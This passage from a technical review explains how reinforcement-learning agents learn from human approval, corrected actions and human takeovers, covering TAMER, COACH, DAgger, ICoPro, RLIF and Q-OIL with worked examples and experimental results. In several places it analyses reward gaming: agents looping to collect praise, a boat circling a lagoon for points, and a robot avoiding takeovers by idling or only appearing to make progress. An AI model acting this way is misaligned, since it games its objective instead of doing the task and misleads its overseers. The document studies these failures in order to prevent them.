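When feedback came after half of the actions and was correct 80 percent of the time, Advise still did best in Frogger, but action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man (0.25 against 0.13). In a larger Frogger with over 33,000 states, only Advise still helped. The other methods needed their weights retuned because the influence of the human feedback faded before the agent had learned enough.

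The feedback in these tests came from a program with access to the best action in each state. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the Pac-Man experiment with 26 volunteers, who judged recorded play. On one board, agents averaged 462 points with the volunteers' labels, 444 with a program's labels and 426 with none. On the other, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The volunteers' labels probably worked better because the program treated only one winning strategy as correct.

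People also gave no feedback after about 30 percent of the actions. When Cederborg and colleagues told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, their labels led to scores of only 447 and 371. The instructions an expert receives can therefore matter as much as whether the feedback comes from a person or a program.

### Approval as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER and Advise both assume that a trainer's judgement of an action doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed that it does in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. For the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the trainer's group. In the third, every dog took the acceptable route, which avoided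 the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary.

On average, people praised the first step of this route when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and criticized it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, their mean rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had always taken this route, and −10.8 if it had been good.

This resembles the *advantage*, a quantity that many learning algorithms already use:

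A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the return expected from state s if the agent carries on with its current policy. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. For an agent that nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent has learned to pick the best, the same action has an advantage of about −1. The advantage of the best action meanwhile falls to zero, so a trainer who follows this pattern can stop praising what the agent has learned.

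The method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer in the place of the critic. After an action with feedback f, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s),

where α is the learning rate, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH climbs to a policy that no small change can improve.

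Real feedback fits this model only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it −18.3. The proof still holds if a trainer's feedback is too high or too low by the same amount for every action in a state, because that shift makes no difference on average. It doesn't cover a trainer who is too harsh on some actions and too kind to others.

Human feedback also arrives late. To account for this, COACH can apply each press to a fading record of earlier actions, but feedback on one action then spills over to the ones before it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH with such a record still converges if the feedback equals the advantage. The advantages of later actions average zero under the current policy by definition, so the spillover cancels out on average. The right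 delay setting varies. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds on a robot, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that just over a second worked for its task and trainers.

An author of the COACH paper used the method to teach a small wheeled robot with a camera five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts, such as going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder.

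The comparison showed that praise can weaken the behavior it is meant to reinforce in TAMER. The trainer taught the robot to stay put near the ball, using many rapid presses, and to drive forward when it could see only the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove off. TAMER's regression had learned to predict a large reward for staying, so the single press lowered its estimate. In COACH, any praise strengthens the action. The study is a demonstration by one trainer who knew the method, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users would run into this fault.

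COACH as published does not use an environment reward. MacGlashan and colleagues expected that combining the two would be straightforward but left it to future work. In an algorithm with a critic, the human feedback could be added to the advantage estimate that already updates the policy.

### Praise that pays for going in circles

All of this suggests that people use approval to communicate with the agent. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this directly in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* by asking 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a garden path into a house without stepping on the flower beds. Each person saw every possible step once, taken by a different dog each time, and responded on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats).

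If people meant their responses as rewards for the dog to collect, they should have made sure that no dog could gain by walking in a circle. A loop on which the responses add up to more than zero is a *positive reward cycle*. On one six-step loop, along the path and back through the flowers, the responses added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave a positive total. They thought that dogs take later treats into account, since 92 percent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

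A two-step loop is enough to show the problem. In the maze from the first section, suppose the agent is two cells from the object and γ is 0.9. A trainer gives +1 for a step towards the object and −0.5 for a step away. These signals clearly show which way to go, but an agent that treats them as reward does better by never reaching the object. Walking straight there earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while stepping forward and back forever earns (1 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.89. To prevent this, the trainer would have to give about −0.71 or lower for each step back.

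The environment reward discourages the loop, because walking straight earns 0.8 and pacing forever earns −1. With reward shaping, the agent therefore still goes to the object if β is below about 1.8. Griffith and colleagues ran into this limit in Frogger, where reward shaping could trap the agent in endless loops unless they kept the human reward very small. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until a ghost chased it away.

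People might learn to avoid such loops once they see an agent exploit them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested this in three experiments with 180 people each. Participants taught learners in real time over ten short episodes. Four kinds of learner tried to maximise the feedback, and two treated it as a signal of which actions were correct.

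People successfully trained the learners that interpreted feedback as a signal. The reward-maximising learners mostly stayed on the path but often didn't go into the house, because they earned more by going back and walking the path again. Their trainers did not reduce praise for steps along the way, and in two of the experiments some of these learners received slightly more of it. Simulated trainers who rewarded only arrival and punished mistakes could teach all six kinds of learner, so the task itself was not the obstacle. If anything, the algorithms that were better at maximising reward were harder for people to train.

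Approval declined as a dog improved, as COACH assumes, but slowly. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, feedback for correct steps was still clearly positive after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days in a row, although the total feedback around the six-step loop was no longer significantly different from zero.

In these studies, about as many people responded to where the dog was as to whether its step was correct. Those who responded to its position praised any step onto the path, even one away from the house. An agent trained with Advise on such feedback would receive "right" for stepping both forward and back, and would need the environment's reward to choose between them. Methods that don't add up approval avoid rewarding the agent for walking in a loop, but they can't learn which direction is correct from feedback that is the same for both.

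### What approval can and cannot correct

The methods differ most when the environment reward is itself wrong.

| Method | Does approval add up around a loop? | What happens if the environment reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Yes | A large enough β can overrule it, at the risk of loops |
| Q augmentation | It cancels out | The correction drops out as the agent learns |
| Action biasing, control sharing | No | The unwanted behaviour returns as β fades |
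| Advise | No | The trainer needs more labels as the agent becomes more certain |
| TAMER or COACH alone | No | It has no effect, because the agent doesn't use it |

In Advise, an agent that has trained for a long time on a faulty reward may give the unwanted action a probability of 0.999. With C at 0.8, each net approval of the right action multiplies its odds by 4, so it takes five to make that action as likely as the unwanted one, and this must be repeated in every state where the fault occurs. With action biasing, the expert could keep β from fading, but the difference in βĤ between the two actions would have to exceed the difference in Q. If Q is 50 higher for entering the lagoon in CoastRunners than for driving on, and Ĥ is 2 higher for driving on, β must be above 25. The agent would then need the approval model for as long as it runs.

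None of these experiments had people correct an agent whose environment reward was faulty. Knox and Stone state that only the environment reward defines good behaviour and that Ĥ provides guidance.

If the agent has learned a shortcut, steering its actions is more promising, because this can lead it into situations where the correct reward exposes the shortcut. But the approval model can learn a shortcut too. In ordinary Pong, for instance, regression can't distinguish the trainer's approval of following the ball from approval of following the opponent's paddle.

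Newer work has mostly confirmed that approval is a form of communication. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect that a punishment which carries a clear message but costs the recipient nothing will work as well as one that imposes a cost. In August 2026, Bahrpeyma described the central theoretical contribution of this line of research as the insight that human feedback is not an environment reward.

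The algorithms have also been scaled up, though with less evidence from real trainers. According to Bahrpeyma, Warnell and colleagues extended TAMER in 2018 to agents that learn from pixels, using short feedback sessions. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extended Advise with a neural network that estimates how likely each action is to be right. The extended version matched or beat the alternatives on average, but only in simulated experiments.

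Approval may also be a poor use of an expert's time if the expert knows what the agent should have done. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report a study by Krening and Feigh in which people either criticised an agent or told it which action to take. Advice on actions took less training time than criticism, produced better performance and gave people a better experience.

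## How do corrected actions retrain a policy?

An expert who knows a better action can name it, and the agent can learn to choose it. The simplest way to learn from such examples is *behaviour cloning*, a form of imitation learning in which a network learns to predict the expert's recorded action from the state. The training doesn't use the environment's reward, so a faulty reward does no harm. But a cloned policy often does much worse than its accuracy on the recordings suggests.

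### Why a copy drifts

The recordings contain only states that the expert reached. When the copy makes a small mistake, it enters a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports this problem in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Recording more laps by a human driver did not help the copy stay on the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumped over obstacles from a distance. The copy often got stuck right in front of an obstacle, where the expert never stood.

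Suppose the copy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the expert's states, and each step adds at most 1 to the loss. Over T steps, it makes about Tε first mistakes, and each can cause errors in up to T later steps, so the extra loss can reach T²ε. With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, that is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so the copy might go wrong at every step.

This is a worst case, but milder cases are also bad. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next. With the same 1 percent error rate, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

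### Asking about the states the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. This policy acts, and reaches states of its own.
3. The expert names the right action for each of those states.
4. The program adds the answers to all earlier examples and trains a new policy on the whole collection.

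Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program then keeps the policy that does best in a validation test. In the kart game, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

The difference matters for an agent with a known fault. Recordings of a good race would never show the CoastRunners boat how to leave the lagoon. With DAgger, the boat would circle there, and the expert would label each state it visited with an action that leads back to the course.

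For DAgger, the bound on the extra cost is roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right after it. If u is 1, the bound for 100 steps and a 1 percent error rate is 1, compared with 100 for cloning. This guarantee has several conditions:

- The expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong turn ruins the rest of the run, u can be close to 100, and the bound is no better than for cloning.
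- Some policy that the network can represent must match the expert in the states collected during training. The 1 percent now refers to these states and not to the expert's own, and it may be harder to achieve there.
- The learner must be *no-regret*, meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues rely on a proof for strongly convex losses, which deep networks generally don't have.
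- There must be enough rounds, in proportion to uT apart from logarithmic factors, and enough data in each.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only that one of the policies produced during training is good. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also cautions that these bounds do not guarantee performance with a finite amount of data.

### How much does asking help?

Later theory narrowed the gap between cloning and DAgger. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a network for giving the expert's action a low probability. The analysis assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the network can represent the expert's policy, and that one policy serves for all time steps. For a given number of demonstrations, the upper bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the expert then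 grows only in proportion to T. Without further assumptions, no method that asks the expert for actions during training can improve on this in general, when data is counted in whole runs.

The comparison changes, however, when the expert answers about single states, as experts correcting an agent often do. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analysed a version of DAgger that asks about one state per run. Let R be the most reward a run can bring, μ the most reward that one mistake can lose if the expert then takes over, and C the effort of giving one answer relative to recording one step. Asking has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ. If R is 100 and μ is 2, for example, an answer must take well under 50 times the effort of a recorded step. On several simulated robot tasks with runs of 1,000 steps, their method matched or beat cloning with half as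 many labels.

Supplying corrected actions can take experts a lot of effort. The original DAgger requires one for every state, and *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so experts find it hard to give good corrections. Some variants request corrections only in unfamiliar or risky states, and others let the expert decide when to take control.

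A stronger model can also replace the human expert. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to fix software, using a 30-billion-parameter model to supply the correct action at every turn. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, 3.6 percentage points more than with the next best training method they tried.

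Whoever the teacher is, DAgger trains the agent to imitate them, including their mistakes. The environment reward could help correct these mistakes, but DAgger doesn't use it.

### Learning from corrections and a proxy reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ICoPro, a method that combines the two signals and assumes that both may be flawed. The agent normally picks the action with the highest estimated value (Q). Training repeats three phases.

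In the *data collection* phase, the agent plays for a while (5,000 steps in most of the Atari games). The program then shows a labeller short segments of this play. The labeller can pick a state and name a better action, or pass if the whole segment looks fine. This requires the labeller to know a better action, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider a restrictive assumption. Their method instead uses people's preferences to repair a proxy reward.

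In the *finetune* phase, the network trains only on the corrections collected so far, until it picks the named action in 98 percent of the corrected states. It does this by reducing a *margin loss*. If a_L is the labeller's action in state s, the loss is

max over actions a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_L),

where m(a) is 0 for the labeller's action and 0.05 for every other action. Suppose the values are 1.00 for left, 1.10 for right and 0.70 for staying put, and the labeller says "left". With the margin added, the three become 1.00, 1.15 and 0.75, so the loss is 1.15 − 1.00 = 0.15. Training raises the value of left and lowers that of right. If both move equally far, the loss reaches zero at 1.075 for left and 1.025 for right, where left leads by exactly the margin. The correction fixes which action comes first, but doesn't tell the network how much reward it brings.

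In the *propagation* phase, the network trains on the proxy reward as well. One loss, L₁, is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and

proxy reward + γ × (the highest value in the next state),

where the value of the next state comes from an older copy of the network, called the target network. A second loss, L_n, does the same over several steps, usually 20. The target network starts as a copy of the fine-tuned one, so the values that the corrections changed spread to earlier states.

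The margin loss stays in use during this phase because training on the recorded play alone could undo the correction. The labeller named the better action after the agent had already taken another one, so the recorded play doesn't show what the better action leads to.

Corrections cover at most 1 percent of the steps in these experiments. For the other states, ICoPro creates *pseudo-labels* by treating the target network's highest-valued action as if a labeller had named it, and it applies the same margin loss. This keeps the policy from changing too abruptly but adds no new information from the person. If the network still follows a shortcut in the uncorrected states, the pseudo-labels will reinforce it.

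The complete loss in the propagation phase is

L = L₁ + L_n + 0.5 × L_labels + 0.5 × L_pseudo.

This sum contains no expert reward. The proxy reward and the corrections both affect the action values, and the outcome depends on which has the stronger effect. As the formulas are written, L₁ and L_n are squared errors, so their gradients grow as a value moves away from what the proxy implies, while the margin loss has the same gradient however large the gap is. A correction can therefore override a slight preference in the proxy more easily than a strong one. Jiang and colleagues mention that one could change the weights if one signal is likely to be worse, but they kept them equal.

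### Simulated labellers

The first test was a driving simulator in which the agent overtakes other cars on a five-lane highway. Jiang and colleagues trained a simulated labeller on one reward, then gave the learning agent either the same reward or one of four alternatives:

| Reward | Changing lane | High speed | Low speed | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's own | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
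| Proxy 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Proxy 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Proxies 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Proxy 1 gives speed more weight relative to crashes, and proxies 3 and 4 don't reward speed at all. These two differ only in scale. After rescaling, proxy 3 gives a reward of 1 for every step without a crash, while proxy 4 gives 0.

With 1,500 corrections over 150,000 steps, ICoPro performed about as well as the labeller under the different proxies. Agents trained on the proxy alone were unstable and often ended up driving worse. Agents trained on the corrections alone matched the labeller's speed and lane changes, but did significantly worse than ICoPro on crashes and distance. A simpler combination of the proxy and corrections, without the finetune phase or pseudo-labels, did about as well as ICoPro here.

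In the Atari games, the proxy was the sign of the game's points, so every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1. In Hero, rescuing a miner is worth 1,000 points and shooting a creature 50, but both count as 1 in the proxy. In Seaquest, neither the game's points nor the proxy includes a penalty for losing a life. The table gives average scores in the original points for the larger of two label budgets. "Corrections alone" is the better of two methods, one that clones all the corrections at the end and one that learns from them round by round.

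| Game | Corrections | Labeller | Proxy alone | Corrections alone | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 8,000 | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 2,000 | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Battlezone | 8,000 | 24,485 | 17,058 | 16,573 | 20,030 |
| Frostbite | 8,000 | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 |
| Alien | 8,000 | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 16,000 | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |
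| Ms. Pac-Man | 8,000 | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 |

ICoPro scored higher than either signal alone in six games and tied with cloning in Alien. Removing parts of its design lowered the score most in Hero, where it fell to 17,805 without pseudo-labels and to 8,398 without the finetune phase. With only 8,000 corrections in Hero, ICoPro averaged 17,863, less than the proxy alone, although scores varied enough between runs that this could be chance.

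These results are little evidence of whether corrections can repair a wrong objective, because the Atari labellers were agents trained on the same signed points as the learner. They had only trained for longer, for instance 4.6 million steps in Seaquest compared with the learner's 2 million. The proxy alone did badly in the table largely because the learner had too little training time, and the corrections passed on skill that the labellers had already gained from the same proxy. The labellers also had an advantage over people, because they compared action values to find the worst mistake in each segment, which a person has to spot by eye.

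### Real labellers

The user study comes closer to the problem of a wrong reward. People gave fewer than 500 corrections in each of three games. In Seaquest, the proxy rewarded only shooting fish, but the instructions asked people to save divers as well, so they supplied a goal that the proxy left out. The resulting agent rescued an average of 3.2 divers per episode. An agent that cloned the same corrections rescued 2.1, and the simulated labeller rescued 1.9, although it had trained for 46 times as many steps.

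On the highway, people taught an agent with proxy 4 to overtake at an average speed of 29.0, near the simulator's limit of 30. Jiang and colleagues could not get this behaviour from the proxy alone. This agent crashed in 22 percent of episodes, compared with 41 percent for cloning. The simulated labeller crashed in only 10 percent but drove at 24.0, so whether the human-taught agent is better depends on how one weighs speed against crashes.

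In Pong, ICoPro scored 7.8 with human corrections and cloning scored −11.3. In the paper's 2024 version, Jiang and colleagues describe the ICoPro agent as more human-like because it hits the ball with a larger part of the paddle, while the simulated labeller prefers the corner. But shots from the corner are the ones that beat the built-in opponent, and the simulated labeller got a full score, so people may have taught the agent a style that looks right but wins fewer points.

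The study reports variation across 50 test episodes per agent but not across repeated training runs, so it is unclear how reliably others would reproduce these results.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (October 2026) also found that a robot did better when it learned from a task reward as well as human corrections than when it imitated the corrections directly. The corrections determined when the robot, which had seven joints, should adjust its movements and in which directions, while the reward determined the adjustment itself. The robot succeeded in 12, 7 and 8 of 12 attempts at three tasks, compared with 3, 5 and 3 when it imitated the corrections. Part of this difference arose because the imitating robot could adjust its joints in any direction, but when the researchers limited it to the same directions, its adjustments still differed from those the reward favoured.

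### When the expert and the proxy share an error

ICoPro assumes that the two signals are usually wrong in different states, so each can correct the other. Suppose each is wrong in 10 percent of states. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1 percent, and exactly one is wrong in 18 percent. If the errors have the same cause, both may be wrong in the same 10 percent, in which case neither can correct the other.

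Independence alone is not enough. In the 18 percent of states where one signal is wrong, the losses conflict, and the formula contains nothing to identify the correct signal, so the policy follows whichever signal has the stronger pull.

A labeller and a proxy reward that share an error will not disagree about it. Suppose an agent in Hero can either rescue one miner or shoot two creatures. The game awards 1,000 points for the miner and 100 for the creatures, but the signed proxy gives 1 for the miner and 2 for the creatures. A labeller that learned from the same proxy will also prefer the creatures. If the agent heads for the miner, the labeller may "correct" it, and the proxy reward then reinforces the correction. More labels only make the agent more certain of the wrong choice.

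*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) proposes that when two learned rewards conflict, an agent should consider a broader range of possible rewards and act more conservatively. This is sensible when one source is wrong, but if both share the same error, they don't conflict and the method doesn't make the agent more cautious.

Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro with flawed corrections. It still performed well when they replaced some of the labels with random actions, as long as fewer than a quarter were random. It also worked with weaker labellers in most cases. In Pong, for example, a labeller that scored around −15 still produced an agent that scored above 10. With a poor labeller, though, more corrections sometimes made the agent worse.

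Random labels are a mild test because they conflict with each other and the proxy reward can outweigh them. People's mistakes are often consistent. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), people cooking dishes from memory made systematic errors because the researchers had made salt and sugar look the same. If an expert and the designer of a proxy reward overlook the same distinction, they will make the same errors in every state where it matters.

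No experiment by Jiang and colleagues isolates the case in which the labeller shares the proxy's fault. The case does occur in the Atari experiments, where the labeller and the proxy had the same objective, and in the highway test where the agent received the labeller's own reward. But the main measure of success was how closely the agent matched the labeller, so copying a shared error could count as a success. A proper test would keep the number and quality of corrections fixed and vary only whether the labeller shares the proxy's fault. Seaquest offers a rough comparison, because the simulated labeller's objective, like the proxy's, gave no weight to divers, and the labeller rescued fewer of them than the agent taught by people. Jiang and colleagues leave open which assumptions about the two signals would guarantee that combining them helps.

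An agent can keep using a shortcut even if neither signal is wrong. In ordinary Pong, an expert who follows the ball has little to correct in an agent that follows the opponent's paddle, and the few corrections fit both rules almost equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about learning rewards. Combining two sources of data narrows down the reward further than using either alone if the sources leave different ambiguities, but most sources from a single environment seem to leave similar ones. The paper suggests adding data from other environments. In Pong, the expert could correct the agent while it plays the lazy opponent, because the two rules lead to different actions against that opponent.

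## What does a human takeover say about reward?

Many robotics researchers let a person watch the robot and take control when something goes wrong, usually with a hand-held device that moves the arm. This replaces asking an expert to name an action for every state. A takeover supplies corrected actions and also shows that the person objected to what the robot was doing.

Researchers have interpreted a human takeover in at least four ways. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trains the agent to copy what the person did. HIL-SERL, introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), stores the person's actions as useful experience and uses the task reward to judge how good they were. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) penalises the robot's last action before the takeover. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues,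 2026) gives a bonus to the person's actions.

Suppose a robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole. It drifts to one side and jams the peg against the rim. A person takes over, lifts the peg and inserts it. If success is worth 1 and Q-OIL's bonus is b, the four methods turn these steps into the following signals:

| Method | Robot drifts | Robot jams the peg | Person lifts it | Person inserts it |
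|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Nothing | Nothing | Copy this | Copy this |
| HIL-SERL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RLIF | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q-OIL | 0 | 0 | b | 1 + b |

### Copying the person

Experts give poor corrections when DAgger keeps switching control between them and the learner. Kelly and colleagues argue that this happens because people rely on feeling the machine respond. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and keeps full control until handing it back. HG-DAgger adds only the actions from these periods to the training data.

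Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. They warn that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks where a person can't quickly notice and react to danger.

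This method has no reward that could be wrong, but the agent also copies whatever the person does badly. A person who takes over late must first undo the agent's mistake, so the agent learns to make recovery motions even when nothing has gone wrong, such as lifting a peg that isn't stuck. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave operators a headset that displayed the robot's planned path, so that they could step in before an error. Agents trained on these early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery motions as agents trained on late ones.

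Copying takeovers can even make a policy worse. In *ROVE* (2026), operators control a humanoid robot with their whole body and hands. When they take over, they often hesitate or pull a hand back while matching their posture to the robot's. A policy trained on these takeovers with HG-DAgger did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, both at wiping a whiteboard and at putting bread in a toaster.

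### Letting the task reward judge

HIL-SERL adds the person's steps to two replay buffers, one that starts with demonstrations and one that holds everything the robot has recently done, and trains the agent on a mixture of both. A human action brings no reward by itself and gains value only if it leads towards success, so the agent can abandon a clumsy correction once it finds something better.

However, the reward does not record that the person objected. In *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time, because pushing it straight through could damage the parts. After training with HIL-SERL, the robot always got the lid in, but followed the prescribed order in only 84 percent of attempts. Its successful attempts took about 2 seconds, compared with 6 for the paper's own method. A success signal that registers only that the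 lid is in place gives the robot no reason to prefer the slower, safer way, even if the person took over each time the robot pushed the lid straight through.

### Penalising what came before

RLIF takes its reward from the human's decision to take over and ignores whether the correction was good. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. RLIF therefore gives a reward of −1 for the step before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier actions. If the same takeover always follows and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the action one step earlier has a value of −0.9 and the one before that −0.81.

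The person doesn't need to know how to do the task well, but they do need to take over mainly when the robot is acting badly. Under this assumption, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variants in simulated tests, and its lead grew as the experts got worse.

RLIF has no task reward, so the highest possible return is zero, and any policy that never causes a takeover achieves it. A robot that holds the peg above the hole does as well as one that inserts it, unless the person takes over because the robot is waiting too long. In that case, the robot can avoid a takeover just by appearing to make progress. If the person stops paying attention, every policy gets the maximum return because nobody takes over.

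Adding a task reward helps if it is large enough compared with the penalties. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) gave 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. Suppose that early in training 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each attempt causes two takeovers. Ignoring discounting, an attempt is worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 on average, while waiting is worth 0 if nobody steps in. Trying is better than waiting only above a success rate of 20 percent, which a robot that has stopped trying won't reach. On real robots, *GAINS* also subtracted 0.05 per step, so waiting was penalized too.

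In one of their experiments, a robot became too cautious when they replaced their training loss with the standard one. Their loss let the large success reward spread quickly through the critic, while the standard loss limits the effect of large errors. With the standard loss, the robot committed fewer safety violations, but its success rate fell by 30.7 percent because it made too little progress. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested HACO, which learns from takeovers without any task reward. HACO succeeded in 0, 6 and 4 percent of attempts at three real tasks. The paper's own method, which uses a task reward, reached 100, 70 and 68 percent. HACO differs from RLIF in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence against RLIF.

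A very small penalty may be enough. Iavorskaia and colleagues subtracted 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05 from the rewards for the three steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the last step. They penalized only the first two takeovers in an episode, so the total was at most about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. In a simple peg task, their robot reached 100 percent success in 8 minutes with this penalty. Without it, the robot reached 92 percent after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help.

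### When people step in, and how well they do

Teegavarapu and colleagues checked these methods' differing assumptions about people before designing their own method. Eight participants familiar with operating robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The team trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its critic to estimate how good each state and action was.

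The robot had made slower progress in the steps before a takeover than elsewhere, and takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a drop in the estimated value. A window of nine steps predicted them best. Unusually bad moves did not explain the takeovers, since the robot's actions fell about as far short of the best available action in those states as in others. The participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the finding may partly reflect their instructions.

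People take over when a robot just waits, which helps RLIF by making idling less attractive. But RLIF gives the whole −1 to the action immediately before the takeover, and that action is often no worse than the robot's other actions.

The corrections were also poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of cases, and the low end is hardly better than chance. Teegavarapu and colleagues also calculated the ratio of the steps needed to reach the goal after a given action to the steps needed after the best one. This ratio averaged 3.16 for actions during takeovers and 1.91 for human demonstrations. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in.

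Some of these actions may have been better than they look. A person might grasp an object from the left when the reference policy has learned to grasp it from the right, and the reference critic may then undervalue a workable plan. Copying the person still causes the learner much the same trouble as copying a mistake, because it pulls the learner towards a plan it isn't otherwise following.

### A bonus that does not reach the mistake

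Q-OIL treats a takeover as a hint about what to try, so it adds a bonus b to the task reward at each step under human control. But an ordinary critic passes rewards back to earlier actions, so some of the bonus would also go to the mistake that made the person step in.

Suppose γ is 0.9, b is 1, a takeover lasts one step, and the robot has not yet discovered how to succeed. The critic learns that the person's action is worth 1. The robot's mistake led to the state in which the person acted, so once the policy prefers the person's action there, the mistake is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The action before the mistake is worth 0.81. A correct action that would have avoided the takeover is still worth 0, so the robot learns to make the mistake.

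Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. For a step with task reward r that leads to state s′, where the policy would choose a′, they learn towards these targets:

task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. The policy then learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. In the example, the optimistic critic values the person's action at 1 and the mistake at 0, while the task critic values both at 0.

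The two critics still matter once the robot knows how to succeed. Suppose the correct action leads to success, worth 1, on the third step. After the mistake, the person's action is the second step and success comes on the fifth. The action values are then:

| Action | One critic | Task critic | Optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistake | 1.56 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
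| Person's action after the mistake | 1.73 | 0.73 | 1.73 |

With one critic, the robot rates the mistake almost twice as highly as the correct action. With two, it rates the correct action higher, and if it does make the mistake, the bonus still rewards it for recovering as the person did.

With a single critic, longer takeovers produce a larger error because the bonuses add up. With the bonus of 0.025 and the γ of 0.99 that Teegavarapu and colleagues used in most experiments, 30 steps of human control would be worth about 0.65, compared with 1 for success. With two critics, no action can gain more than 0.025.

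The design closely resembles action biasing, which Knox and Stone used to combine approval with a task reward. The design's two targets differ only by the bonus, so an action's optimistic value exceeds its task value by b times the share of its stored examples that came from a person. In both methods, the human signal affects which action the agent chooses but does not enter the values it passes back.

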